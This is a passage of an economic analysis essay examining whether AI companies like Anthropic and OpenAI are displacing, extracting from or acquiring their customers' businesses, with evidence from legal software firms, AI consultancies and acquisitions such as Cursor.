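RELX attributes its continued growth to its specialist data, which newer competitors lack. Koopman (2026), in *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm*, adds that law firms are using more of RELX's AI research tools, but warns that the longer-term threat from AI is still untested.

That caution is sensible, because subscription revenue can take a while to fall after customers decide to leave. Thomson Reuters (2026) gets 88% of its revenue from recurring sales. A law firm that decided in February to switch to Claude might still have been paying for Westlaw in September. But if many firms had decided to switch, some of their contracts would have come up for renewal by then. Recurring revenue still grew by 9%.

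Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, looked more exposed than Thomson Reuters or RELX. It launched in 2022 without their archives of case law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) said legal software firms might be in trouble if their products were little more than a "wrapper" for an AI company's model. Semafor later named Harvey and Figma as the main losers from Anthropic's products.

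Harvey's results don't support that. Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, reports that it had 1,300 customers in March and more than 3,000 in September. Over the same period its annual recurring revenue roughly doubled to more than $400 million, and its valuation rose from $11 billion to $15.6 billion. (Harvey itself gives $15.5 billion, according to Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*.)

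Harvey's average revenue per customer fell from perhaps $150,000 a year to about $130,000. It may have signed up smaller firms, or it may have had to lower its prices. Figma has given customers more AI credits for the same money, which its finance chief says could reduce revenue in the near term. Competition from AI companies may therefore cost software firms some income, to their customers' benefit, even while sales are growing.

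All of these firms are also building their own models. Harvey trained one called Tenet from the open-weight model Kimi K3, and Harvey sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well. Figma's in-house model now does twice its earlier share of the work. Thomson Reuters has Thomson LLM, which it hopes to sell, and Cursor was training models before SpaceX bought it. Lower costs would justify building these models even if Anthropic had never launched a competing product, but they also give the firms an alternative if their supplier treats them badly.

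These companies are unrepresentative of Anthropic's customers. Thomson Reuters and RELX are large and old, and Harvey has raised more money than any other legal AI company. A five-person startup that summarised contracts would not have published quarterly results before it closed, so displacement among small software firms could be much more common than these figures suggest.

### How much the new markets are worth

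Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, about 11 times those of Thomson Reuters. If Anthropic took all the revenue of Harvey and Thomson Reuters' legal division, about $3.6 billion a year, its revenue would rise by only about 4%. The same amount would raise OpenAI's revenue, which is more than $40 billion a year, by about 9%.

Coding is a larger market for AI companies than legal work. Cursor alone was selling more than Harvey and Thomson Reuters' legal division combined, and engineering teams account for most of what businesses in Ramp's payment data spend on AI. This may be why all the leading AI companies have coding apps.

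Much more money goes to the professionals who use the software. American law firms take in roughly $400 billion a year, about five times Anthropic's sales. To earn more from law than a software firm does, an AI company would have to charge law firms far more than they now pay for software, or sell legal work itself. No leading AI company is known to have opened a law firm.

### Consultancies with private-equity partners

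AI companies have begun selling one kind of professional work, helping other businesses install AI. OpenAI set up the OpenAI Deployment Company in May 2026 with the investment firms TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield. Anthropic's venture, Ode, followed in July, with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman as partners and a planned investment of $1.5 billion. Ode asks some clients for bonuses tied to results.

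财联社's *Anthropic进军欧洲咨询业，加速抢食传统IT咨询市场* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the private-equity firm Hg agreed in October to back a third such venture, a European consultancy with offices in London and Berlin that should open by the end of the year. Anthropic is investing its own money. The consultancy's engineers will design products for clients and help with AI projects that clients have already started. Its main customers will be companies that sell software to businesses and companies in other office-based industries.

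These ventures compete with Accenture and the Big Four accounting groups, which earn large fees from similar projects. The ventures are still very small by comparison. Accenture employed more than 700,000 people in 2025, while Hg's existing team of AI specialists for its own companies has 150. The established firms also benefit from demand for AI. City AM reported that AI work had helped raise revenue at EY, one of the Big Four, to $57 billion.

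The ventures don't depend on AI doing all the work. In October Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, said Ode could not keep up with demand. The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* says that AI companies and their partners are still working out how to hire enough engineers. In August Ode bought the consultancy Casper Studios, its second such purchase since May (Dina 2026, *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios*). If Claude could do everything a consultant does, Ode would have little reason to buy consultancies.

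The consultancies also help AI companies sell their models. Hornstein's *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* describes the purchase of Casper as part of an effort to increase businesses' use of Claude. A bank that hires Ode gets software that runs on Claude and then pays Anthropic to use Claude, so Anthropic has no reason to want the bank to close.

The private-equity partners own hundreds of companies and hope that AI will raise those companies' profits. If the AI companies charged enough to take most of the gain, Blackstone and Hg would be helping to reduce the value of their own investments. Their involvement suggests that they expect the owners of client businesses to keep a good part of the gain.

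### Businesses that AI companies own

Anthropic's purchase of the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio in the spring is the clearest case of an AI company owning a business outside software and consulting. The reported price was $400 million, about 0.03% of Anthropic's current value. Developing a new medicine often costs more than $1 billion and takes many years, so the purchase doesn't yet threaten a company like Pfizer. But it gives Anthropic people who know how drug companies work, which would help it either discover drugs or sell AI to companies that do.

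Thrive Holdings, like the AI roll-ups described earlier, buys service businesses and uses AI to change how they work. OpenAI has taken only a minority stake in it. Thrive's strategy is very close to the one in *The Last Company*, except that investors own the firms and AI companies mostly supply them. An accounting firm's owner may well lose out to such a group, but the group will be another client of the AI company and can change suppliers.

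Abramovitch thought trading was the best business for an AI company to run itself, but there is no confirmed case of a leading American AI company running a trading business. The best-known connection between the two businesses is a trading firm that moved into AI, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which founded the AI company DeepSeek.

The most ambitious plan was Elon Musk's Macrohard, which was meant to simulate whole software companies with AI. Sixteen months after Musk announced it, Macrohard is not publicly known to run any company.

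Musk's own purchase of Cursor does not fit the idea well. SpaceX had engineers, AI models and an enormous number of chips. If it could have simulated Cursor with these, it would have had no reason to pay $60 billion for it. After owning Cursor for less than four months, SpaceX renamed the app and said it had also rewritten it "from scratch" and made it three to ten times faster. SpaceX could evidently replace the code quickly, so most of the price must have been for other things, such as Cursor's customers, reputation and staff. This is good evidence against premise 2, that the AI's owner could supply everything a business has besides its workers, and it comes from the industry where that premise should be easiest to satisfy.

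### What the companies say they want

Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, defended the company's record by pointing out that Claude Code "didn't kill Replit and Cursor", two coding apps. He told the same audience that Anthropic was trying to "elevate the floor of what's possible". Altman likewise says OpenAI wants to provide a platform for other companies.

Critics focus more on what AI companies could do. Brookings argues that they want to be "both trusted business partners and deadly commercial rivals", and that any customer whose market they enter risks losing access to their models. Semafor adds that AI companies have a credibility problem because they trained their models on other people's writing without asking.

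Mohiuddin is right that the best-known coding apps survived. But an AI company can hurt its customers without intending to replace them, and because it earns fees from them, it has an obvious reason to say it means no harm. The critics are right about this conflict of interest, but most of the damage they describe has not happened yet.

Anthropic both supplies Thomson Reuters and competes with it. Thomson Reuters had used Anthropic's software to rebuild CoCounsel, its legal assistant. Then, within three weeks, Anthropic released a competing product, which cut Thomson Reuters' market value by a sixth in a day, and welcomed Thomson Reuters' chief executive to an Anthropic event. Anthropic can earn money whether lawyers stay with CoCounsel or switch to Claude.

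### Displacement, extraction or acquisition?

In most of these cases, the displacement is mild. AI companies are winning sales that software firms might otherwise have made, although the larger software firms are still growing. AI companies have not displaced the law firms, designers and banks that use the software, and these customers now have more products to choose from.

Acquisition is the largest route into customers' markets by dollar value, but only because of Cursor, which cost 150 times as much as Coefficient Bio. SpaceX paid Cursor's owners a price that reflected years of expected growth, so it took over the business without taking its value from them.

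Extraction, in which AI suppliers take most of the gains from AI, is the hardest to find. If it were happening, their customers' profit margins should be falling. Thomson Reuters' adjusted margin barely changed, at 35.5% in the third quarter compared with 35.8% a year earlier. Its operating profit fell by 22%, mainly because the previous year's figure included a large gain from selling its remaining stake in another business. Ode's bonuses come closest to extraction, but fewer than one in ten of its clients pay them.

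Launching a product requires very few of the six premises behind the argument that AI companies will replace other businesses, though people who expect this often treat launches as the first step. Anthropic could sell Claude Code while AI still needed human programmers, OpenAI and Google offered comparable models, and Cursor was paying Anthropic fees. As *Up the Stack* argues, competition between AI suppliers is itself a reason for them to launch such products. More launches would therefore be weak evidence that AI companies will eventually run hospitals and banks.

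Anthropic published its legal plugin on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and by the end of the month LexisNexis had built it into its own product. An AI company that believed premise 3, that using AI pays better than selling it, would instead have kept its best legal technology to itself and opened a law firm.
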